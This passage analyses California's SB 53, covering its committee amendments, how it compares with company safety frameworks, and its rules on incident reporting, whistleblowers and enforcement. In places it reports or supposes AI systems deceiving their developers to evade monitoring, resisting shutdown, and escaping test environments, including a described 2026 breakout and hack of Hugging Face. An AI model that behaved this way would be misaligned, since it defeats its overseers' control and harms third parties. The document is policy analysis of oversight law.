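In the bill's findings, the Legislature would have declared that developers had "already voluntarily committed" to creating safety protocols and releasing the results of risk assessments. In a letter to the committee, the sponsors wrote that some of the required elements came from the Stanford transparency index.

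The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) considered the bill on 16 July, and Wiener agreed to several amendments, most of which made it stricter. One change is unusually easy to trace back to the companies. The 8 July text did not mention capability thresholds, and committee staff thought this was a gap because thresholds were "ubiquitous" among developers. They took their examples from the working group, which in June had quoted statements from OpenAI and from a Google model card as evidence. Wiener then added thresholds to the bill. Developers would now have to publish their thresholds, explain what they would do at each one, and tell the Attorney General the first time a model reached one.

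The committee also added annual audits, but delayed them until 2030 because there were few qualified auditors. Staff compared a law without audits to letting students grade their own exams. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially followed its own protocol, and would have identified any passages too unclear to check. An auditor could have reported that wording as vague as Anthropic's 2023 misuse threshold was impossible to verify, without deciding what the company should have promised.

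A third addition limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. Staff said this would protect startups and noted that Anthropic had used the same figure in its own transparency proposal, published on 7 July.

The table shows the main changes between July and the text of 5 September, the last major rewrite before the bill passed.

| Provision | 8 July | After the July committee amendments | 5 September |
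|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Only those with revenue over $100 million | Only those with revenue over $500 million, counting affiliates |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Capability thresholds | Not mentioned | Publish them and report the first crossing to the state | Publish them |
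| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Assessments of risks from internal use | Public | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Maximum penalty | Left blank | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on the violation | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who can change the definition of a covered developer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |

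### What the September amendments removed

The same committee considered the bill again on 11 September. By then, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Wiener had narrowed it in several significant ways "to address opposition concerns". The changes its staff listed include dropping the audits, raising the revenue floor to $500 million, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, making assessments of internal use confidential, and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections.

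The $10 million limit in the July version, before the cut in penalties, applied only to a second or later knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The limit for a first such violation was already $1 million. For an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, such as publishing a report late, the limit was $10,000, and a developer that fixed its first such violation within 30 days paid nothing.

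The September text dropped the grace period and replaced these tiers with a single limit of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. This cut the maximum for the worst violations to a tenth of what it had been, but raised the maximum for a late report a hundredfold. A court would presumably impose far less than $1 million for a late report, but the change still gave trade associations a new reason to object.

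Even the top penalty of $1 million is small for a company that the framework duty covers. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and a smaller share for developers with more. Newsom had asked for severe and enforceable consequences. This limit is clear enough, but it is hard to call severe unless a developer commits many violations.

Comparing the two texts shows further cuts that the committee's list leaves out. Developers no longer had to:

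- disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model that they controlled;
- explain how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments;
- report the first time a model reached one of their thresholds;
- publish the reasoning behind a decision to release a model;
- state how much access outside testers had, whether they were independent and what restrictions the company had placed on them.

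The September text requires developers to disclose only the extent of testers' involvement. This is a loss for the working group's approach, because the group had said readers needed to know the amount of access and the restrictions on disclosure to interpret such tests. The sponsors' July letter had also linked the reasoning requirement to the group's report, naming it as the clause that implemented the recommendation on "safety cases", the arguments developers make that a model is safe enough.

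The definition of an incident also became narrower. The July version of the bill required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, but the September version required a report only if the theft caused death or injury. The July rule would have been better for early warning, because the state could have prepared for misuse of a stolen model before anyone was hurt.

The September changes also strengthened the bill in some ways. The text now explicitly required developers to "comply with" their frameworks, review them at least once a year, and describe the internal governance that would ensure compliance. Smaller developers, which the July committee text had exempted entirely, now had to publish a short transparency report and follow the incident and whistleblower rules.

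### How the size test survived

SB 53 does not solve the coverage problem that Newsom raised. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces the test of model cost with a test of company revenue. The framework requirement therefore would not apply to a dangerous model from a small company, however capable the model was.

Committee staff justified the revenue test with the working group's remark that computing power works best as an initial filter. But the group's report advised against tests based on a developer's size, because small companies, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models. The group also worried that a size test would catch large firms in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids catching those firms by requiring a developer to meet the computing threshold as well, but its revenue test can still miss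 small companies that build risky models.

A July provision would have given the Attorney General some power to adjust the definition as technology changed. The September text instead requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the Legislature each year from 2027. The recommendations can use criteria other than computing power and revenue, such as a model's capabilities, but the definition changes only if legislators pass another bill.

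Newsom signed it anyway, plausibly because SB 1047's strictness had bothered him more than its use of model size. He had objected to strict standards for large models with harmless uses, and a company has much less reason to resent an unnecessary disclosure than an unnecessary ban, audit or safety standard. The working group had also given him the evidence he had asked for, and Wiener could present SB 53 as the result of its work.

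### What companies and trade associations asked for

Anthropic was not among the bill's registered supporters in July. By 11 September it had endorsed the bill in a letter describing features of the September text, such as confidential summaries of risks from internal use. Anthropic told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches.

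Anthropic wrote that, without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It would have preferred federal rules, but thought AI was advancing too fast to wait for Washington. It also contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it said had plagued SB 1047.

SB 53's basic design resembles what Anthropic had proposed for SB 1047. The state requires developers to have a framework and be honest about it, but leaves the content to them. In 2024 the legislature had refused five of Anthropic's requests, and the September text of SB 53 roughly met four of them. It has no customer checks for cloud providers, allows 15 days for incident reports, leaves contractors out of the whistleblower rules, and excludes lawful federal activity from catastrophic risk. The fifth request was to limit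 whistleblower protection to reports of false statements and breaches of a framework, but SB 53 also protects reports of serious dangers to the public. Anthropic had also wanted a developer with a poor protocol to share liability for a catastrophe, and SB 53 creates no such liability.

This overlap doesn't prove that Anthropic's lobbying was decisive. The trade associations also objected to covering contractors, for instance, and any author trying to avoid a second veto would have looked for provisions to remove.

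In a public letter to Newsom in August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The bill's September text is narrower. It lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate only federal rules that are at least as strict as California's, so a European code would not qualify. Committee staff thought this provision might lead to a national standard for incident reports.

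Google, Meta and OpenAI do not appear on the committee's September lists of supporters and opponents. Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which wrote to the committee jointly with the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. That letter is the closest the committee's record comes to a position from either company, though an association's letter reflects a compromise among its members.

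The Chamber of Commerce and its allies had already made detailed requests in July, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted. They wanted:

- a test based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size;
- no power for the Attorney General to redefine who was covered;
- one definition of danger in place of several overlapping ones;
- less detailed protocols, since a description of a company's security could help attackers;
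- permission to rely on existing model cards, with a high-level summary of tests;
- some protection for developers that made false statements without intending to;
- clear limits on responsibility for models that other companies had modified;
- 60 days to correct violations before the state could impose a penalty.

The September text met most of these requests at least in part. It removed the Attorney General's power, merged the definitions, simplified the disclosures, allowed system cards to serve as transparency reports and excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith. It did not meet the requests on developer size, modified models or time to correct violations.

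In their July letter, the associations objected to counting contractors as employees, but suggested a new category of "covered person" that would have protected both groups. The legislature went further and left contractors out of the September text. Committee staff pointed out that outside testers and auditors would therefore have no protection under the bill. Contractors who test models for dangerous abilities are among the people most likely to notice that a company has misreported its results.

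The associations said in September that the amendments had improved the bill, but still opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. They objected to quarterly reports on internal use, to possible leaks of those reports from the state, and to a $1 million penalty for what might be a paperwork error. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright.

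It is unclear who wanted the revenue floor at $500 million. Anthropic had suggested $100 million, and the three associations that wrote in September disliked any test based on size. The associations' July letters do not explain why the audits were removed either, because they were about the 8 July text, and the committee added audits later.

### Whether the cuts followed existing practice

The September amendments to SB 53 mostly kept the duties that leading developers already met and removed the ones they didn't, as one would expect if the bill simply codified what firms were doing. They kept the requirements for published frameworks, capability thresholds and reports at a model's release, all of which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already produced. They removed the requirements for mandatory audits, public reports on internal use and a detailed account of what outside testers could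 see and say, none of which was standard practice.

Even here, the existing practices were mostly those of a few firms. Committee staff noted in July that model cards varied widely in detail and depth, and average scores on the transparency index were low across the 14 developers it covered. Requiring every large developer to do what the best ones do therefore changes more than the word "codify" implies.

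The description does not fit several duties that survived although no leading developer was known to perform them. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must also run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and give anyone who raises one a monthly update. The working group's recommendations, and the gaps it identified in company practice, explain these duties much better than anything in the company frameworks does.

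It also does not hold for some of the cuts. Wiener dropped the requirement to tell the state when a model had reached a threshold, though this would have added little work for developers such as Anthropic and Google, which were already announcing such things in public. He also dropped the shutdown disclosure, which would have been almost no burden because it only required a developer to say whether it was able to carry out a shutdown.

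Two other September changes, the revenue floor and the penalties, are not evidence for or against the claim, because neither corresponds to anything a company could have been doing voluntarily. The revenue floor determines which companies have duties, and the penalties are the consequences for neglecting them.

Most of the cuts made it harder for people outside a company to check its statements. The cut provisions on auditors, reproducible tests, published reasoning, testers' independence and protection for contractors would all have served the "verify" half of the working group's "trust but verify" approach. In July the committee had written that the bill's goals would "necessarily require third-party verification", but in its letter Anthropic credited the September text with implementing "trust but verify" through disclosure requirements.

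Some verification remains, since employees who handle safety incidents can report violations and the law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the information SB 53 requires beyond what companies already published goes mainly to the state. Incident reports, employees' reports to the Attorney General and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the public gets yearly reports on incidents and employees' disclosures, with the details combined and the companies' names removed.

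## What SB 53 requires compared with what companies already did

In the findings that open the enacted text, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Legislature declared that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" a best practice of writing, using and publishing safety frameworks. It also said that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", and concluded that the government and the public needed mandatory, standardised reports.

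SB 53 roughly matches the frameworks companies had in force just before Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and its new demands mostly concern reporting. This roughly fits the legislators' view that the companies deserve credit for the frameworks and that the law is needed to fix uneven reporting. In several places, however, the companies' own promises went further than the act.

### Which developers the act covers

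At least one model had probably passed SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations when Newsom signed the act. Some commentary claims that no model has, which would mean that the act covered nobody at the time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates training compute from public evidence about chips and training time, has put Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, at several times the threshold. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so this is an estimate, but it would have to be several times too high for Grok 3 to fall below 10^26. The act also covers developers as soon as they begin training a model that they intend to take past the threshold.

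The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers). Later training matters more than it used to. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes the company's faster releases to reasoning advances that "unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm". This trend weakens any compute threshold, because a developer might reach a dangerous ability well below 10^26.

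Companies that adapt someone else's model are a harder case. A startup that downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and trains it a little more has a model above the threshold, because the original run counts. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the startup has used very little, so it probably has no duties under the act. SB 53 lacks the separate fine-tuning threshold that SB 1047 had for this case.

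The revenue test for large developers includes affiliates' revenue, so it covers Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division regardless of their own sales. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a startup that first passes $500 million in 2026 must have a framework from January 2027. Until then, it has only the lighter duties of a smaller developer and isn't subject to the act's civil penalties.

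The duties also depend on which risks the act counts as catastrophic. A risk qualifies only if the harm would come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang used a model to attack a hospital network and directed it at every step, the act as worded would apparently not treat the risk of such an attack as catastrophic, however many patients died, because humans supervised the model. OpenAI's threshold for dangerous cyber ability does not require that human supervision be absent.

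In other respects the definition is broad. A foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work would materially contribute to the harm is enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts this with New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, under which the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and one that nobody could reasonably have prevented. But SB 53 excludes harm from information that people can already find in similar form outside an AI model, and it doesn't count a fall in share prices as damage.

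### The ten subjects of a framework

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects. The table compares these requirements with version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 14 May 2025, and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. "Present" means the document addresses everything the act names under that subject, even if only in general terms. "Partial" means it leaves out something the act names, and "absent" would mean it does not address the subject at all.

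| Subject | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| National and international standards, industry best practice | Present. Section 4.2 draws on ISO 42001, SOC 2 and NIST 800-53 for security | Present. Appendix C.3 draws on ISO 27001, SOC 2 and NIST SP 800-53 for security |
| Capability thresholds | Present. Section 2 has two for weapons and two for automated AI research | Present. Section 2.2 has High and Critical levels in three areas |
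| Mitigations | Present. Section 4.1 lists seven criteria for safeguards on ASL-3 models | Present. Sections 4.1 and 4.2 match safeguards to threats and measure their efficacy |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | Present. The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide (3.3, 4.3), and the deployment rules cover employees' use (1) | Present. The Safety Advisory Group reviews covered deployments, including "significant agents deployed only internally" (3.2) |
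| Third parties | Present. Section 7.2 promises outside expert input on tests and safeguards | Present. Section 5.2 provides for outside tests of models and safeguards when the company thinks them warranted |
| Updating the framework | Partial. Section 7.1 says who approves changes, but nothing defines when a modified model needs new disclosures | Partial. Appendix B promises a yearly review, with the same gap |
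| Security of model weights | Present. The ASL-3 Security Standard (4.2) | Present. Security controls for High models (C.3) |
| Critical safety incidents | Partial. Section 7.1 plans for stolen weights and severe jailbreaks, but not for loss of control | Partial. Appendix C.3 covers the response to security incidents only |
| Internal governance | Present. Responsible Scaling Officer, board and a channel for reporting breaches (7.1) | Present. Safety Advisory Group, company leadership and a board committee (Appendix B) |
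| Risks from internal use, including models that get round oversight | Partial. Requires a case on misaligned models only once a model can replace a junior researcher (2) | Present. Requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" of models with High cyber ability (2.2) |
| **Total** | **7 present, 3 partial, 0 absent** | **8 present, 2 partial, 0 absent** |

Fifteen of the twenty cells are marked present and none is marked absent, which supports the Legislature's finding for these two companies. The marking is generous, but the act is also lenient, because it requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject without setting a minimum for the approach. A company could probably satisfy the item on third parties by writing that it uses them when it sees fit, which is close to what OpenAI wrote. Assembly committee staff called the bill "very light-touch".

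A stricter reader would change several cells to partial. Both companies use outside standards only for security, and neither had thresholds for every danger on the act's list. OpenAI's provisions on third parties and internal use have so many conditions that they may not amount to commitments. With these changes, Anthropic would have five subjects present and OpenAI four, but neither company would have omitted a subject entirely.

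The five partial marks fall on three subjects, and in each the act uses its own concept, which the companies had little or no reason to address. Legislators defined the category "critical safety incident." The item on updating requires a developer to explain when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, and such reports were not compulsory in the spring of 2025. Companies also had less reason before the bill to write down what they would do if a model used internally circumvented oversight. Anthropic mentioned AI systems that try to subvert their operators' goals as an example of a future risk for which it expected to refine its framework.

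Anthropic had thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons but none for cyberattacks, which it placed under "ongoing assessment" because the necessary safeguards were not yet clear. OpenAI had thresholds for cyberattacks but had moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, arguing that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. SB 53's definition covers all of these dangers, subject to the condition on human supervision.

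OpenAI, like Anthropic, had much larger disasters in mind than legislators did. It based its thresholds on "severe harm", which it defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that could help someone kill 300 people with a chemical weapon would pose a catastrophic risk under the act, but OpenAI's tests might miss it because they prioritize biological threats, which could be more severe. A developer that wanted to reuse its old thresholds would need some reason to think they also cover smaller disasters.

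The companies' tests were stricter than SB 53 in one respect. To judge how much a model helps a would-be attacker, Anthropic compared it with the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI with the tools available in 2021. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, with no fixed date. As more dangerous material appears online, the definition covers less of what a model can tell people, while the companies' baselines stay the same.

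Google DeepMind's framework covered many of the same subjects. The company published version 3.0 on 22 September 2025, a week before Newsom signed the bill. Like its predecessors, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) starts from capability levels at which a model needs extra precautions. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) said the new version described in more detail how the company identifies risks, analyses a model's capabilities and explicitly decides whether a risk is acceptable. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, the new version also expanded the oversight of internal deployments. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) reports that it extended safety reviews to models that might resist shutdown or control. These additions correspond closely to the act's tenth subject,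 risks from internal use. The bill had covered those risks since July, but Google may well have had its own reasons for addressing them.

Google DeepMind's record of updates also fits SB 53, which requires companies to review their frameworks at least once a year. Its current summary page, *Frontier Safety*, dates the first three versions of its framework to May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025, with less than nine months between successive versions. Anthropic took almost 13 months to replace its first policy. That gap would have been legal under SB 53 if Anthropic had reviewed the policy in between and decided not to change it.

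Meta and xAI had policies too, and OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that Meta's had partly informed its own criteria for deciding which risks to track. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the nonprofit formerly called ARC Evals, lists both companies among the twelve that had published policies by that December. The list doesn't show how many of the ten subjects each policy covers, so it doesn't establish that other companies match the high totals for Anthropic and OpenAI.

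METR's figures also give some support to the complaint about uneven practice. Sixteen companies promised such policies at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. With twelve policies published a year and a half after the summit, at least eight of the twenty had not kept the promise. Some of those companies may be too small for SB 53 to cover.

### Promises the act does not require

SB 53 never requires a developer to stop developing a model. Anthropic had promised not to train other models of equal or greater ability if a model needed ASL-3 security that the company hadn't yet put in place. OpenAI's rule was to halt further development of any model with Critical abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. The act requires a developer to describe how it applies mitigations, so a framework with no commitment to pause would comply. But a company whose framework includes such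 a commitment must honour it.

Anthropic had also volunteered for something close to the audits that Wiener dropped from the bill in September. About once a year, it would commission a third party to review whether it had followed its policy's main procedures, which it said nobody had done before for a policy of this kind. Much like the dropped audits, the review would cover procedure and not substance. The promise was still new, though, and Anthropic would have chosen both the reviewer and the commitments to check.

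OpenAI had promised to publish its reasoning whenever it decided to go ahead with a major release, another duty that Wiener cut. Anthropic promised to publish each new version of its framework before it took effect, with a log of the differences. The act is looser on timing, giving developers 30 days to publish a material change, but stricter in requiring them to publish a justification for it.

Anthropic weakened a commitment in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the last change it made before SB 53. ASL-3 security no longer had to prevent theft of model weights by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with standing access to them. Anthropic published the change in its log and argued that models at that level did not need such protection. SB 53 requires only that a company publish such a change and give a reason for it.

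Both companies had also reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a rival released or was about to release a dangerous model without comparable protections. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI set tighter conditions, requiring itself to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. The act neither forbids clauses like these nor requires the conditions attached to them. It could make such clauses rarer by requiring every large developer to have a framework, but a rival could comply with a weak one.

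### Transparency reports

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under their frameworks.

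The leading companies already did most of what SB 53 requires for transparency reports. Anthropic's baseline rules included a model card for significant new models, and it had promised to publish summaries of its test reports and safeguard reports when it released a model. OpenAI had promised to publish the scope of its testing and the results in each risk area for major deployments. Since these documents can serve as transparency reports, neither company needed a new kind of document.

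SB 53 adds a deadline and a wider trigger. OpenAI's promise covered "major deployments" and gave no date, so the company could decide which releases were major and when to tell the public about the tests. SB 53 requires the report by the time of release, and it also covers "substantially modified" models. The wording is still vague, but the developer must explain in its framework how it interprets the phrase, and people outside the company can compare its later releases with that explanation.

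The rules on redaction are also new. Anthropic and OpenAI had said they would leave out sensitive details. The act allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose. It must also keep the full version for five years, so a court could later compare it with the published one.

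SB 53 is unusual among laws of this type in requiring developers to publish their disclosures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that similar duties in the EU's AI Act require disclosure directly to regulators. A regulator can ask follow-up questions and request more detail than a company would publish. Public reports let researchers, journalists and rival companies compare developers, but these readers cannot demand missing information.

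SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to a third party. A limited release to a few chosen customers counts, but giving the model to outside testers doesn't if testing is the main purpose. A separate, confidential reporting duty covers models that only the developer's own staff and systems use.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must send these summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months by default. A developer can set another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the office in writing, and the act doesn't require the office to approve it. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to see them.

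Neither framework promised anything like this to a state government. The nearest precedent is the commitment in Anthropic's policy to notify a US government entity if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. Anthropic also expected that it would probably share evaluation details with the federal government if it decided not to release a model publicly. Officials would have learned about some unreleased models this way, but only when a model crossed a threshold or Anthropic held it back. Regular summaries also cover the months when neither happens, and over time they could show officials a trend.

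OpenAI's framework applied to some agents that the company used only internally, and employees could ask for a summary of the test results. OpenAI was therefore already doing some of the assessments that SB 53 requires, but its framework had no provision for reporting them to a government.

How much the state learns depends on the developer. The act requires a summary of "any assessment" but doesn't list what the summary must contain, so a company that made no assessment in a quarter would arguably have nothing to send. The framework's tenth subject limits this loophole, because each large developer must describe how it assesses internal risks and then do what it described. But the developer decides how often to make the assessments. Anthropic's policy called for a full round of tests only when a model had become notably more capable, which it defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute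 or six months of accumulated improvements. A company on that schedule could have little to report for two quarters in a row.

### Critical safety incidents

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger. The office's form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office doesn't have to review their reports.

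The act recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

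Developers have to report the first three kinds of incident only after harm has happened. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of its test environment, gets into another company's servers and does $3 million of damage before anyone notices. Nobody is hurt, so this isn't a reportable loss of control, and the damage is far below the $1 billion threshold. The developer has to report it only if the model used deception against the developer itself and the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether the episode meets those conditions, and it has good reason to hope that it doesn't.

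The fourth kind is the most original part of the list because it covers a warning sign that may not have hurt anyone. It resembles behavior OpenAI had reported from its tests of o1. Results from a test designed to elicit the behavior don't count, so developers aren't penalized for testing for it, but the same behavior in ordinary use could count.

Reporting incidents to a state on a deadline was new for all the leading companies. Anthropic had promised to run exercises and to prepare for stolen model weights and severe jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). Its Responsible Scaling Officer had to promptly notify the board of any policy breach that posed material risk. OpenAI planned to monitor security incidents around the clock, but had given safety drills lower priority than continuous testing. Both companies mentioned contacting law enforcement as one possible safeguard.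 Under these arrangements, executives and directors would have been told of a serious incident and decided whether to tell anyone outside the company.

### Whistleblower protection

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from retaliating against certain employees who raise concerns, and from using a contract or policy to stop them from doing so. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the act, or that a catastrophic risk from its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public.

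Large developers must also share the reports from their anonymous internal channel with officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director accused in a report.

The companies already had reporting channels, and these were open to more people than SB 53 requires. Any OpenAI employee could raise concerns about breaches of its framework under the company's Raising Concerns Policy. Anthropic's staff could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. Anthropic had also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. SB 53 protects reports to officials and managers but doesn't cover speaking to the press.

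The act's main addition is a right that employees can enforce. Under a company policy, an employee who suffered retaliation for a report depended largely on the company to put it right. Now the employee can sue, and only has to show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop while the case is running, taking into account the chilling effect on other employees, and can make the company pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins. Every frontier developer must also tell covered employees about these rights.

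Critics say that the late amendments left little of this protection. Before September, the bill's text protected any "employee", and contractors too. Digests of the bill's successive versions, reproduced on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site, show that "employee" became "covered employee", which the act defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That describes a safety team and perhaps some security staff. It would probably exclude an engineer who trains models, or a manager who sees test results before they go to the press office. In a company of thousands, the act's special protection might cover a small minority.

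The same amendments extended the protection to employees of smaller frontier developers and opened the anonymous channel, previously meant for dangers and false statements about risk, to reports of any breach of the act. The whistleblower chapter also defines an incident slightly more broadly, counting theft of weights even if it causes only property damage. This affects which employees the chapter covers, not what a developer must report to the state.

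How much the cuts harm employees outside the safety team depends on what they want to report. California already protected all employees who disclose violations of the law, and SB 53 keeps that protection. A large developer now breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, so the existing protection covers an engineer who tells the Attorney General that her company skipped a promised test. Before the act, skipping the test might have broken no law, so even after the cuts, SB 53 gives these employees more protection in this respect than they had.

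An engineer outside the safety team may have no protection if she reports that a model is dangerous even though the company has followed its framework. Her report discloses no violation, so California's general whistleblower law may not cover it, and SB 53 protects reports of danger only when they come from the safety team. Contractors have even less protection, because SB 53 doesn't cover their reports of either violations or danger.

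## How the law holds a company to its own framework

SB 53 lets the state enforce promises that a company wrote for itself. A large frontier developer decides what its framework promises, and no state official has to approve the text. The developer must then publish the framework, put it into practice and comply with it. Under the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, a large developer faces a civil penalty if it:

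- fails to publish or send the state a document that meets the act's requirements;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Before SB 53, a company that broke a promise in its framework mostly risked its reputation. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A large developer that did the same now would breach both its framework and the duty to publish a transparency report.

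### Changing a promise

A company can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, objects that a developer can discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy", even at the expense of public safety.

The justification has to be honest, because it is a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, but the act doesn't require it to be good. Suppose a company claimed to have dropped a test because the results were unreliable, while its internal emails showed that the test was delaying a launch. The Attorney General could sue over the justification even though the company was free to drop the test.

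The act also leaves open which version of a framework binds a company between changing it and publishing the change. Suppose a company drops a promised test from its framework on 1 March, releases a model on 5 March and publishes the new framework on 30 March. It has met the deadline for publishing, and it can argue that the promise no longer applied when it released the model. But for four weeks its website described a test it had stopped doing, and the Attorney General could call that misleading.

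### Honest mistakes and redactions

The act excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An executive's sincere belief in an unreasonable claim is therefore not enough.

This exception doesn't excuse a developer for failing to follow its framework. If a developer hires a contractor to run a promised test and the contractor falsely reports having run it, the developer is probably excused for repeating that claim in its transparency report. But it has still failed to comply with its framework, because the test was never run.

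On a literal reading of SB 53, even small lapses count as violations. A company that promised ten testers and used nine has not complied, because the act applies the word "materially" to false statements but not to breaches of a framework. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that trade associations had asked legislators to limit enforcement to material failures, but the act has no such limit. The Attorney General can still ignore trivial breaches, and the size of a penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

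Companies can redact trade secrets and security details from the published framework, but only as far as "necessary". The redacted passages probably still bind them, because the act defines a framework as a company's "documented technical and organizational protocols", which is broader than the published text. Outsiders cannot spot a breach of passages they cannot read, so enforcing them depends on employees or on the Attorney General obtaining the full version.

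### Who can enforce the promises

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, an essay critical of the act, calls this a bottleneck because the office has to weigh AI cases against hundreds of other priorities. People injured by a model cannot sue under SB 53, but the act leaves their rights under other laws intact.

To enforce a company's promise, the Attorney General also has to learn that the company has broken it. Legislators dropped the independent audits, so ARI expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. It thinks the state may end up pursuing only fairly egregious cases.

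Once a case comes to light, the Attorney General can demand evidence without relying on SB 53. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of an offline test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The California Department of Justice subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the attack and related risks, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In November the state sued, alleging a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Claims of this kind don't depend on what a company promised in its framework.

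### What a broken promise costs

The maximum penalty is $1 million "per violation", but the act does not define a violation. Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as one. If a developer promised four tests before each release and then released five models without running any of them, a court could count one continuing failure to follow the framework (a maximum of $1 million), five defective releases ($5 million) or 20 missed tests ($20 million).

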